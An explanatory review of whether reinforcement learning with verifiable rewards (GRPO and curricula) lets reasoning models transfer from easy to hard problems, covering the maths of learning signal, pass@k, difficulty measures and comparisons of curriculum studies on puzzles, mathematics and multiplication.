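# Easy-to-hard transfer in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for reasoning models

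## Background: learning from checked answers, and what transfer means

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, and it is the main technique behind reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open training recipe. Earlier recipes scored answers with a reward model, a second network that predicts how good an answer is. The Tulu team replaced the reward model with a simple function that checks the answer.

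Easy-to-hard transfer is improvement on problems harder than the ones in training. Whether RLVR produces it, and how much, bears on what the method teaches a model. A model that scores better on hard problems after training on easy ones may have learned something that extends to harder problems, or it may only have become more reliable at what it could already do.

### One step of training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the current model writes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at each problem. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. For a mathematics problem, a program compares each rollout's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the code against a set of tests. A correct result earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. This is called an outcome reward because it depends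 only on the final result. A muddled derivation therefore earns full reward if it reaches the right answer, and a mostly correct one earns nothing if a late mistake makes the answer wrong. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the rewarded rollouts more probable and the others less so, and the process repeats with the next problem.

The usual rule for turning rewards into an update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each rollout against the others on the same problem. In a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i has the advantage

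A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. It would get +2.65 if it were the only correct one of the eight, and +0.38 if seven were correct.

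### Why difficulty decides how much the model learns

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such a zero-advantage group provides no learning signal for GRPO. If a fraction p of the model's rollouts on a problem are correct, the chance that a group of G rollouts has zero advantage is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, this is less than 1% for a problem the model solves half the time. At p = 0.05, the chance of eight straight failures is 0.95⁸, so about 66% of groups contain no success. This rises to 92% at p = 0.01 and to 100% at p = 0, however large the group.

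This is common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that includes the success rate of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would yield no signal on a given pass. With groups of 64, 17% still would. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems in its 64 attempts and always solved 7.2%. These figures describe one fixed model, and the share of problems without signal changes during training. In the paper's simulated run, that share rose because the model came to solve more problems on every rollout.

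Mixed groups also differ in how useful they are. The variance of a 0-or-1 reward is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to 0.0475 when p is 0.05. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, call this variance "learnability". They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that for several common algorithms the expected gain from one update is at most proportional to it. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the variance also sets a lower bound on the distance between the starting model and the optimum of the training objective, so this bound is also highest when p is one half. Foster and colleagues tested the idea on small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters). When they picked the highest-variance problems at each step, training reached the ordinary run's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps and ended 1.6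 to 2.7 percentage points higher.

GRPO complicates the argument because it divides by the standard deviation. Foster and colleagues point out that this cancels the variance out of their bound. Bay and Yearick calculate the effect exactly for a single step. If k of G rollouts are correct, the update equals √(k(G − k))/G times the contrast between the correct and incorrect rollouts. A problem's average weight in the update is therefore roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is its success rate. This curve is flatter than p(1 − p) but has the same peak. Without the division, other things equal, a problem with a 5% success rate has 19% of the weight of a problem with a 50% success rate. With the division, it has 44% in very large groups, but only about a quarter in groups of eight, because so many of those groups contain no correct rollouts and produce no update.

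Larger groups help but require more compute. By the same calculation, a problem the model solves half the time needs 11 rollouts to deliver 95% of the signal it would give in an unlimited group, and one it solves 5% of the time needs 69. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, avoids wasting updates on zero-advantage groups by discarding them and sampling replacements. Neither measure helps with a problem the model never solves (p = 0). To get better at such problems, the model has to practice on other problems or get outside help, such as a hint.

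### Counting what a model can solve at all

A single average score hides the difference between a problem the model solves one time in fifty and one it never solves. To distinguish them, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts on a problem is correct. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

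In practice p is unknown. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard way to estimate pass@k. Draw n rollouts, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Substituting the observed success rate, c/n, for p in the formula gives a biased estimate. Pass@1 and pass@100 can differ widely. The paper's code-writing model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. Three of the problems printed in the paper had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

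In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) define coverage as the share of problems that at least one sample solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues to fix, they raised a model's coverage from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250.

"Never solves" therefore always means "did not solve within some number of tries". A problem with a true success rate of one in a thousand will go unsolved through 256 rollouts about 77% of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, discuss the opposite error, in which a model reaches the right final answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning. The chance of at least one such answer grows over hundreds of tries, whereas it is close to impossible for code to pass a full set of tests by luck. Partly for this reason, researchers dispute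 how much a high pass@k proves about a model's reasoning.

### Test sets, and three meanings of "hard"

Most experiments on RLVR report results on some of the following sets.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Many experiments use a 500-problem subset, MATH500.
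- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The 2024 set has 30 problems from two papers, so a single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.
- OlympiadBench collects olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics. Experimenters often take only a mathematical part of it, such as the 675 problems in *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025).
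- LiveCodeBench gathers programming problems by date, which lets testers choose ones newer than a model's training data. The version that Yue and colleagues used has 279 problems from August 2024 to January 2025.

That list, from grade school to olympiad, is ordered by difficulty for people. So are the levels in MATH, where the first problems in a middle-school contest are often level 1 and AIME problems are level 5. These labels are easy to obtain and understand, and much of the work on easy-to-hard transfer relies on them.

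GRPO depends on p, though, which varies between models and changes during training. A problem can be hard for one model and trivial for another, or hard at the start of a run and easy by the end. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sort problems by how many tries a model needs to get its first correct answer. A problem is easy if the model solves it on the first try, hard if it takes 9 to 32 tries, at the frontier if it takes 33 to 256, and beyond the frontier if it is still unsolved after 256. Their frontier group corresponds to what other researchers call the edge of competence, the problems a model usually fails but sometimes solves.

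A problem can also be harder because its solution chains together more steps. The number of basic steps or skills in the chain is the problem's composition depth. For example, multiplying longer numbers takes more steps, and a puzzle that needs ten moves is deeper than one that needs three. Experimenters who generate problems with a program can set the depth exactly, which they can't do with contest labels.

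*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the three measures agree, using the public results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six test sets. It estimated each question's difficulty for models with the Rasch model, a statistical tool from school testing that infers the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers jointly from which questions each test-taker got right. These estimates agreed poorly with human measures of difficulty. The best correlations were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. In MATH, the number of steps had almost no correlation with difficulty for models (−0.08). On several other sets, longer answers went with slightly easier questions.

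So the meaning of a result about "easy to hard" transfer can depend on how difficulty is measured. If people assign the difficulty labels, the "hard" test problems may include many that the model already solves half the time, and good scores on those are weak evidence of transfer. Kordi and colleagues suspect that earlier work overestimated transfer for this reason. Labels can also be wrong in the opposite direction, since a training set labelled "easy" may contain many problems that the model can only just solve.

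### Elicitation and generalization

The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study. Elicitation means making a model do more reliably what its base model could already do some of the time. Generalization here means learning a skill in training that lets the model solve harder problems the base model could not solve within a stated number of rollouts.

Elicitation and generalization both predict a rise in pass@1, the score usually reported, so that score cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ for pass@k at large k. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and the base model solves 60 of them one time in five and the other 40 never. Its pass@1 is 12% and its pass@256 is 60%. If training only elicits what the model can already do, it might raise the success rate on the 60 problems from 20% to 80%. Pass@1 would then rise to 48%, while pass@256 would stay at 60%.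 If training also raised the success rate on ten of the other 40 problems from zero to 10%, that would be evidence of generalization, but it would add only one point to pass@1 while raising pass@256 to 70%.

Cai and colleagues use the same test. If the large-k score stays at or below the base model's, they infer that training has mainly shifted probability among solutions the base model already had. If previously unsolved problems become solvable under the same budget, they infer that the boundary has moved. Elicitation can also lower pass@k at large k, because a model that concentrates on its most likely approach may stop producing an unusual one that used to work on some rare problem. Yue and colleagues reported this pattern across many models, with the trained model ahead at k = 1 and the base model ahead at large k, though other researchers dispute what it means.

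Easy-to-hard transfer is separate from this distinction. Suppose a model trains only on easy problems and its success rate on hard ones rises from 5% to 30%. That is transfer, and it may be useful, but elicitation explains it well enough because the base model could already solve those problems occasionally.

The distinction is also less clear for problems with many steps. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, errors are independent, and the base model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so a pass@256 test will almost always count the problem as unsolved. If practice on short problems raises the reliability of each step to 98%, the model will complete the solution 36% of the time, and the same test will count it as solved, even though the model could already do every step. A change from unsolved to solved is stronger evidence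 of generalization than a rise in pass@1, but it does not prove that the model acquired a new skill. To show that, one also has to know how well the base model could do the individual steps.

### Where the question came from

Researchers study easy-to-hard transfer partly because problems of suitable difficulty are expensive to produce and become too easy as models improve. The older motive comes from AI safety research on scalable oversight, which studies how to train a system on tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge. Doctoral students and PhD holders can get as many as 40% of specialised physics questions wrong, even when the questions have objective answers. If training on problems that people can check improves performance on problems they cannot, the hard tasks need less supervision.

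Two studies from 2024 tested this before RLVR was common. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave models easy questions with correct answers, either as training data or as examples in the prompt. This usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement on hard questions that hard examples would have produced. They guessed that easy data "elicits latent knowledge". In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained evaluators on MATH problems of levels 1 to 3, then used them to score, and later to train, models on levels 4 and 5. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than finding one.

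Later results from Kordi and colleagues were less encouraging. They split each of six test sets into ten bands by how hard the questions were for models, then trained on one band at a time and tested on the other nine. Gains were largest in neighbouring bands and shrank as the difficulty gap widened, and scores sometimes fell below those of the untrained model. The bands were small, with about 130 examples each for GSM8K and MATH, so these runs may understate what a large easy training set can do. The study also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce solutions from a data set. RLVR reinforces the model's own solutions, so a limit on transfer under supervised fine-tuning may not hold under RLVR.

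## Scheduling puzzles and mathematics from easy to hard

GRPO learns nothing from problems that a model never solves, so one remedy is to start with easier problems and move up. A curriculum is a rule that sets which difficulties a model trains on and when. Two groups tested easy-to-hard curricula for RLVR and reached opposite conclusions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported that a well-chosen schedule more than doubled a small model's accuracy on hard number puzzles. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) compared five orderings and found no consistent difference. Both groups trained small open models with GRPO, and each gave all of its schedules the same number of updates.

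### E2H Reasoner: four levels and four schedules

Parashar and colleagues call their method E2H Reasoner, short for "easy to hard". They sort training problems into four levels (trivial, easy, medium and hard) and keep a fifth, harder level out of training to test transfer. They ran it mainly on three kinds of problem:

- Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which the model lists the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. The training levels take 1, 2, 4 and 6 moves, and the held-out level takes 8.
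- In Countdown, the model combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. The training levels have 2 to 5 numbers, and the held-out level has 6.
- For MATH, they trained on levels 1 to 4 and held out level 5.

A schedule sets the probability of drawing a problem from each level (trivial, easy, medium or hard) at each step of training. The balanced schedule draws from each level with 25% probability throughout, which is ordinary GRPO on mixed data. The sequential schedule, the traditional form of curriculum, finishes one level before starting the next. The cosine schedule starts with the four levels, from trivial to hard, in the ratio 3:2:1:0 and shifts smoothly to 0:1:2:3.

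The Gaussian schedule works like a window that slides over the levels. Number the levels k = 0 (trivial) to 3 (hard). At step t of T, the probability of drawing level k is proportional to

exp(−(x_t − k)² / 2σ²), where x_t = 3(t/T)^β

The centre of the window, x_t, moves from 0 to 3 over the run, and σ sets the window's width. When the centre sits on one level, a neighbouring level has 41% of that level's weight at σ = 0.75, 14% at σ = 0.5 and 0.03% at σ = 0.25. β sets how quickly the window leaves the easy levels. At β = 0.25, the centre passes the easy level after 1% of the run and the medium level after 20%. At β = 0.75, it passes them after 23% and 58%.

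Every run had 1,600 steps and 12,800 training samples. A wrong answer in the right format earned partial credit, so the reward was not purely an outcome reward. The table shows the percentage of problems that the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered correctly, with one answer per problem and no random sampling.

| Schedule | Blocksworld, hard | Blocksworld, held out | Countdown, hard | Countdown, held out | MATH, level 4 | MATH, level 5 (held out) |
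|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Balanced | 21.1 | 2.6 | 18.1 | 9.2 | 46.3 | 25.7 |
| Sequential | 5.8 | 0.7 | 31.5 | 12.6 | 46.7 | 25.6 |
| Cosine | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 47.6 | 28.6 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9 | 7.3 | 18.9 | 7.3 | 47.9 | 26.5 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 41.0 | 19.2 | 48.7 | 27.6 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 10.2 | 46.7 | 26.3 |

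The most striking result is on Countdown, where the base model solved 0.1% of the hard puzzles, balanced GRPO raised this to 18.1%, and the best Gaussian schedule raised it to 41.0%. The training mix included hard puzzles, though, so only the held-out results measure easy-to-hard transfer. On held-out six-number puzzles, the same schedule reached 19.2%, compared with 9.2% for balanced training.

On MATH, by contrast, balanced training on levels 1 to 4 raised level 5 accuracy from 8.2% to 25.7%, and no schedule added more than three percentage points to that. Most of the transfer therefore came from training on the easier levels, regardless of order.

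In their 2026 conference talk slides, Parashar and colleagues add that their trained models solve problems that the base models fail to solve in up to 256 attempts. That would count as generalization on the pass@k test, but it compares trained models only with their base models, so it doesn't show that the schedule works better than balanced training. The improvement could also come from performing each step more reliably, since Countdown solutions chain several operations.

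### Leaving out the easy levels

Parashar and colleagues also varied which difficulty levels were in the training mix while sampling them evenly. In Blocksworld, the small model solved no hard (six-move) problems when it trained on hard problems alone or on medium and hard ones. Adding the easy level brought its accuracy to 55.5% on two-move problems and 15.5% on four-move problems, but it still solved no six-move problems. Its accuracy on those reached 21.1% only when the mix also included one-move problems.

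On MATH, training only on level 5 problems lowered the same model's accuracy at that level from 8.2% to 3.7%. The group concludes that small models largely cannot learn to reason directly from difficult examples.

Their other results show that this conclusion is too broad. On Countdown, training on hard puzzles alone reached 18.1% on the hard level, matching the balanced mix. This model solved none of the two-number puzzles, so it had learned something narrow, but it did so from problems with a starting success rate of 0.1%. The partial credit for format may have helped it start learning.

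The larger Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could learn from level 5 of MATH alone. Training on that level raised its score from 20.0% to 36.8%, the same score it reached with balanced training on levels 1 to 4. In Blocksworld, the 3B model did best when trained only on hard problems, solving 72.4% of six-move problems and 48.3% of the held-out eight-move ones, compared with 53.3% and 23.2% for the best easy-to-hard schedule. Before training, it solved 1.0% of six-move problems.

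However, a 1% starting success rate does not guarantee that hard-only training will work. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also started at 1.0% on those problems, and it scored zero on every level after hard-only training.

### How much of the gain comes from order?

Parashar and colleagues state that the 41.0% on Countdown is the best result from three Gaussian settings. The other two scored 18.9% and 17.1%, about the same as balanced training. The best setting for Countdown did worse than balanced training on Blocksworld, and the best setting for Blocksworld gained almost nothing on hard Countdown puzzles. A developer with a new kind of problem would have to try the settings to know which to pick.

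The Gaussian schedule changes the mix of difficulties as well as the order. With β and σ both at 0.5, the model trained on 13% trivial, 23% easy, 36% medium and 28% hard problems over the whole run, instead of 25% of each. Isolating the effect of order would require training on those same problems in random order. The group did not run that comparison, so part of the Countdown gain may come from the extra medium problems.

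The cosine schedule offers a cleaner test. By its symmetry it draws 3,200 problems from each level, just as the balanced schedule does, so the two differ only in order. The results on hard problems point in every direction:

| Model | Blocksworld, balanced → cosine | Countdown, balanced → cosine | MATH level 4, balanced → cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.1 → 0.0 | 18.1 → 15.8 | 46.3 → 47.6 |
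| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.3 → 52.0 | 41.7 → 35.7 | 57.4 → 58.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.9 → 0.0 | 47.9 → 0.0 | 22.0 → 34.3 |

Easy-to-hard order raised MATH scores each time, though by little more than a point for the two Qwen models. Llama's 12-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because balanced training had left that model slightly below its untrained score of 24.1%. On the puzzles, the same change of order produced results from a 14-point gain to a total loss.

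Parashar and colleagues blame the collapses on overfitting, arguing that the model sees so many trivial problems early on that it settles into short, simple answers. In their 2026 version, they call it essential to fade out the easy problems. Yet when they replaced GRPO with DAPO, which discards zero-advantage groups, the small model's accuracy on four-move Blocksworld problems under the cosine schedule rose from 15.5% to 96.4%. The order of the problems was the same, so the collapse probably had as much to do with unstable optimization as with the curriculum.

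Some of the published figures also conflict. The small model's balanced score on hard Blocksworld problems appears as both 21.1% and 26.3%. For the 3B Qwen model on hard Countdown puzzles, the balanced score is 41.7% in one table and 23.6% in another. The set of scores that includes 41.7% matches one of the Gaussian runs at all five levels, which suggests a copying error. If 23.6% is right, the cosine schedule scored 12 points above the balanced one there, not 6 below it.

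*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller effects on the same kinds of problem. It compares ordinary GRPO with a depth-increasing curriculum, which moves from shorter chains of reasoning to longer ones, on the same 1.5B model. Pass@k, averaged over a range of k, was 40.5% with the curriculum and 36.0% with ordinary GRPO on Countdown, 38.2% and 36.3% on MATH, and 8.4% and 8.3% on Blocksworld. On Countdown, the gain was largest on the easiest level (68.8% to 79.0%) and small on the hardest (3.8% to 5.2%). There was no gain on the hardest level of MATH.

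The evidence from competition mathematics is thin. After training on MATH, the small model solved two of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (6.7%) with either E2H schedule and one (3.3%) with balanced GRPO. Pass@32 rose from three problems to five. On OlympiadBench, pass@1 rose from 7.3% to 8.7% with the Gaussian schedule and to 10.0% with the cosine schedule, while pass@32 rose from 33.3% to about 40%. These gains are more persuasive than those on AIME, but still modest.

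### The theorem, and the assumption that carries it

Parashar and colleagues also prove that a curriculum can need fewer samples than learning the hard task directly. They treat training as K separate stages of rising difficulty. Earlier stages are easier and may tolerate more error, so each stage costs only a fraction r of the next one. If the last stage costs one unit, the whole curriculum costs at most 1 + r + r² + … + r^(K−1). Direct learning costs m units. The curriculum is therefore cheaper whenever

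r + r² + … + r^(K−1) < m − 1

A curriculum saves samples overall if its early stages use fewer samples than they save on the final one. This depends on m, the factor by which the hard task requires more samples for a model that skipped the earlier stages. The proof assumes that m is greater than 1 without deriving its size, so it assumes the point in dispute, which is whether practice on easy problems reduces the samples needed to learn hard ones.

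The group gives an example that meets the condition, with three stages, r = 1/1.4² (about 0.51) and m = 1.8. The curriculum then requires 1.77 units and direct learning requires 1.8, a saving of under 2%. With the same values but four stages, as in the experiments, the curriculum would require 1.90 units, more than direct learning.

Bu and colleagues describe when training from easy to hard would greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a solution takes L steps and the base model picks at random among d options at each. It finds the full solution about once in d^L attempts. If training can reward the first step alone, then the first two, and so on, each stage takes only about d attempts, because the model already knows the earlier steps. With ten options and four steps, this is roughly 40 attempts instead of 10,000. This requires intermediate problems whose success rates fall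 gradually, and a model that carries over what it learned at each stage.

Neither theorem settles whether order matters, because both compare a curriculum with training on the hard task alone rather than with a shuffled mix that also contains the easy problems. Bu and colleagues point to a theoretical result on mixed difficulty in which a large enough share of short problems makes learning fast. In the E2H paper, Parashar and colleagues also compare their curricula with hard-only training. They call the curricula 2.5 to 3 times as sample-efficient, but they count only the hard problems, and every run used 12,800 samples in total.

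### Five orderings of the same easy problems

Mordig and colleagues set out to test order directly. They generated all their problems with programs, so that the models could not have seen them before, and defined difficulty by the structure of the solution. They trained only on low difficulties and tested on higher ones:

- Linear-depth problems, from a generator called MathGAP, are word problems in which each step uses the previous result. Alexander has 20 litres of milk, which is 16 more than Matthew, Olivia has 19 more than Matthew, and so on. Training used 1 to 5 steps and testing went up to 18.
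- Part-whole problems, also from MathGAP, state how many things each person has and ask for the total. Training used 2 to 10 quantities and testing went up to 19.
- Knights-and-knaves puzzles ask which characters always tell the truth and which always lie, given what they say about each other. Training used 3 to 6 characters and testing went up to 10.

The baseline drew problems at random from all the training difficulties. Two schedules used one difficulty at a time, one going from easiest to hardest and the other in reverse. The remaining two widened the range step by step, one starting with only the easiest level and the other with only the hardest.

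All five had the same number of updates. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B, the model that gained most. The last column shows the one-level-at-a-time curriculum.

| Test problems | Base model | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear depth, 5 steps (in training) | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Linear depth, 6 steps | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Linear depth, 8 steps | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
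| Linear depth, 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Linear depth, 11 to 18 steps | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Part-whole, 10 quantities (in training) | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Part-whole, 11 quantities | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Part-whole, 13 quantities | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Part-whole, 16 to 19 quantities | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Transfer was large, but the order of the training problems added nothing. On the longest part-whole problems, the base model scored 0.00. It scored 0.53 after training in random order and 0.52 after training with the curriculum. With 128 test problems per difficulty, gaps of a few points are within the noise. There was no consistent advantage with the other orderings, the five other models or the knights-and-knaves puzzles either, and answer length hardly varied with the schedule.

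The part-whole result is weaker evidence of reasoning than it appears because, as Mordig and colleagues note, a model can solve these problems by adding up every number in the text. The base model already solved 59% of problems with up to six quantities, so training may mainly have taught it to apply one simple procedure reliably to longer lists. The score of 0.00 also comes from a single attempt per problem, so it is weak evidence of what the base model could do with 256 attempts.

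Elicitation could also explain much of the gain on linear-depth problems, even though these require the model to track intermediate results. If errors were independent, a score of 0.39 on five steps would mean that the base model got each step right about 83% of the time, and the trained model's score would imply 98%. Accuracy on ten steps would then rise from 0.15 to 0.81. The observed rise, from 0.05 to 0.60, is similar in size but lower at both ends, so long chains cause some additional errors beyond those expected from single steps.

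Mordig and colleagues also tested supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues found to transfer poorly. RLVR generally improved accuracy on the harder problems where the model had some initial ability, while supervised fine-tuning sometimes lowered accuracy below the base model's on part-whole problems and knights and knaves. In the E2H experiments, however, supervised fine-tuning of the small Qwen model reached 16.5% on held-out Blocksworld problems, more than any of the GRPO schedules, but 0.0% on held-out Countdown puzzles.

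### Small sets of easy problems, and answers cut short

Easy training data do not always transfer this well. *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on only 100, 200 or 500 problems, either all easy or evenly mixed in difficulty. A problem counted as easy if at least two thirds of ten models solved it. The problems involved counting (filtering a range of integers, then counting or summing what remains), graphs (for example, finding the largest set of unconnected nodes) and the positions of objects on a grid.

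Training on 500 easy counting problems raised accuracy on a test set of all difficulties from 31.3% to 44.2%. Training on 100 mixed problems did equally well, so the group claims that mixed data can be five times as sample-efficient. However, training on 500 mixed problems gave only 35.5%. On graph problems, training on 500 easy examples raised accuracy from 29.4% to 36.5%.

These averages do not show where the gains were. The models trained on easy counting problems did well on easy test problems and failed on harder ones. On graph problems, neither kind of training helped beyond the easy test problems. The abstract nevertheless states that models trained on simpler tasks can generalize to more complex ones, and the grid problems best support this. Training on easy grid examples alone roughly doubled accuracy, from 26.1% to between 49.9% and 56.7%, and also improved accuracy on the harder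 question types.

Token limits are one possible explanation for the graph failures. Bauer and colleagues capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, and larger graphs need longer answers. The program could not extract an answer in 59% to 65% of the rollouts from easy training and 67% to 73% of those from mixed training, largely because the model had reached the limit. Those cut-off rollouts cannot show what the model learned about harder problems. Mordig and colleagues, by contrast, checked how long the solutions were before setting limits of 2,000 tokens for the word problems and 6,000 for the logic puzzles.

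The counting reward may have done similar damage. It deducted 0.1 for each reasoning step beyond five, up to 0.3, although some problems took seven. The group also ran each configuration only once, and the run with 100 easy counting problems became unstable and ended below the base model.

### Where order could still matter

Much of the disagreement disappears when the effect of including easy problems is separated from the effect of their order. The most striking E2H result, the rise from 0 to 21.1% on hard Blocksworld problems, came from adding easy levels to a balanced mix. Every schedule Mordig and colleagues tested included easy levels at some point, so their null result concerns only order. The cosine comparison in the E2H paper does not consistently contradict that result.

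The base model's success rate may explain why the training schedule mattered more on Countdown than on MATH. The small Qwen model began at 16.0%, 5.6%, 1.7% and 0.1% on the four Countdown levels, from trivial to hard. If every problem in a level had that level's average success rate, about 75% of groups of eight rollouts on trivial puzzles would contain a correct answer, compared with 31% in a balanced mix and under 1% on hard puzzles. Starting with trivial puzzles would more than double the number of groups with a correct answer early in the run. On MATH, the same model began at 17.6% even on level 4, so balanced training wastes far fewer groups.

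This kind of advantage should shrink as training continues, because the model soon starts to solve harder problems under any schedule. A curriculum could then speed up learning without changing the performance the model eventually reaches. Mordig and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for this, since they compared final scores after a fixed number of steps.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) provides evidence that a curriculum speeds up learning. In its experiments on logical proofs, the training needed grew as a power of the proof's depth, and a curriculum lowered the exponent from 1.70 to 1.33. Doubling the depth then multiplies the training needed by 2.5 instead of 3.2. In a richer logic, the exponent fell from 2.60 to 2.30. The saving grows with depth, so it could easily go unnoticed in a test on short chains.

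Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found the opposite in a controlled experiment with a fixed budget. They trained a model of 107 million parameters from scratch on synthetic stories, so they knew which difficulties it had seen before RLVR. They then gave it 220,000 problems, either shuffled together or arranged from easy to hard in three or six stages. Shuffling worked best and six stages worked worst. The researchers suggest that each change of stage makes the model forget some of what it learned and use part of the budget to adapt. They ran each version once, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

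All the E2H runs used 12,800 samples, so Zhu and colleagues are mistaken in suspecting that the E2H gains arose because the total budget was not fixed. A more plausible explanation for the conflicting results is that the two groups scored different sets of problems. In the staged runs, the model improved on the harder problems but got worse on others, and its average over all difficulties fell. The E2H headline figures cover only the hard and held-out levels. On Countdown, the sequential schedule also raised the small model's accuracy on hard puzzles, from 18.1% to 31.5%, while its accuracy on two-number puzzles fell from 96.1% to 57.7%.

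## Multiplication with longer numbers, and a theory of mixed difficulty

Mordig and colleagues found that a shuffled mix of easy problems worked as well as an ordered schedule. One possible reason is that the model learns the easiest problems in the mix first, and these prepare it for harder ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of RLVR at the Edge of Competence*, developed a mathematical theory of this process and tested it on integer multiplication. The conference version, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, calls the process an implicit curriculum. Their main claim is that the process works when the difficulties in the mix are close together and stalls when there are large gaps between them.

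### Training on one length at a time

Each problem asks for the product of two random N-digit numbers, and an attempt counts as correct only if its final answer matches the product exactly. Lucky guesses are practically impossible, since the product of two five-digit numbers has nine or ten digits. The group trained two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem for 1,000 updates. They tested them on 200 new problems of each length, generating one answer per problem without random sampling.

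The 1.5B model passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers, and it also improved on neighbouring lengths. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, it scored zero for all 1,000 updates. This would happen if nearly every group of five-digit attempts had zero advantage.

The 4B model learned from four-, five- or six-digit numbers alone. In all three cases, its accuracy improved on numbers with three to nine digits, so practice on four-digit numbers helped with numbers more than twice as long. Accuracy dropped sharply on much longer numbers. This is clear easy-to-hard transfer, but Huang and colleagues measured only pass@1, so it could still be elicitation.

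### Mixing lengths, with and without gaps

The group then trained each model on mixed lengths. Every problem's length came at random from a fixed set, with no schedule.

| Model | Closely spaced lengths | Widely spaced lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 digits | 3, 6, 9 digits |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 digits | 4, 10, 18 digits |

With closely spaced lengths, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after the model had improved substantially on the previous one, and the model reached what the group calls "non-trivial accuracy" on the longest. When the lengths were widely spaced, the model made little progress for a long time after learning the shortest numbers, and its accuracy on the longest stayed at zero throughout.

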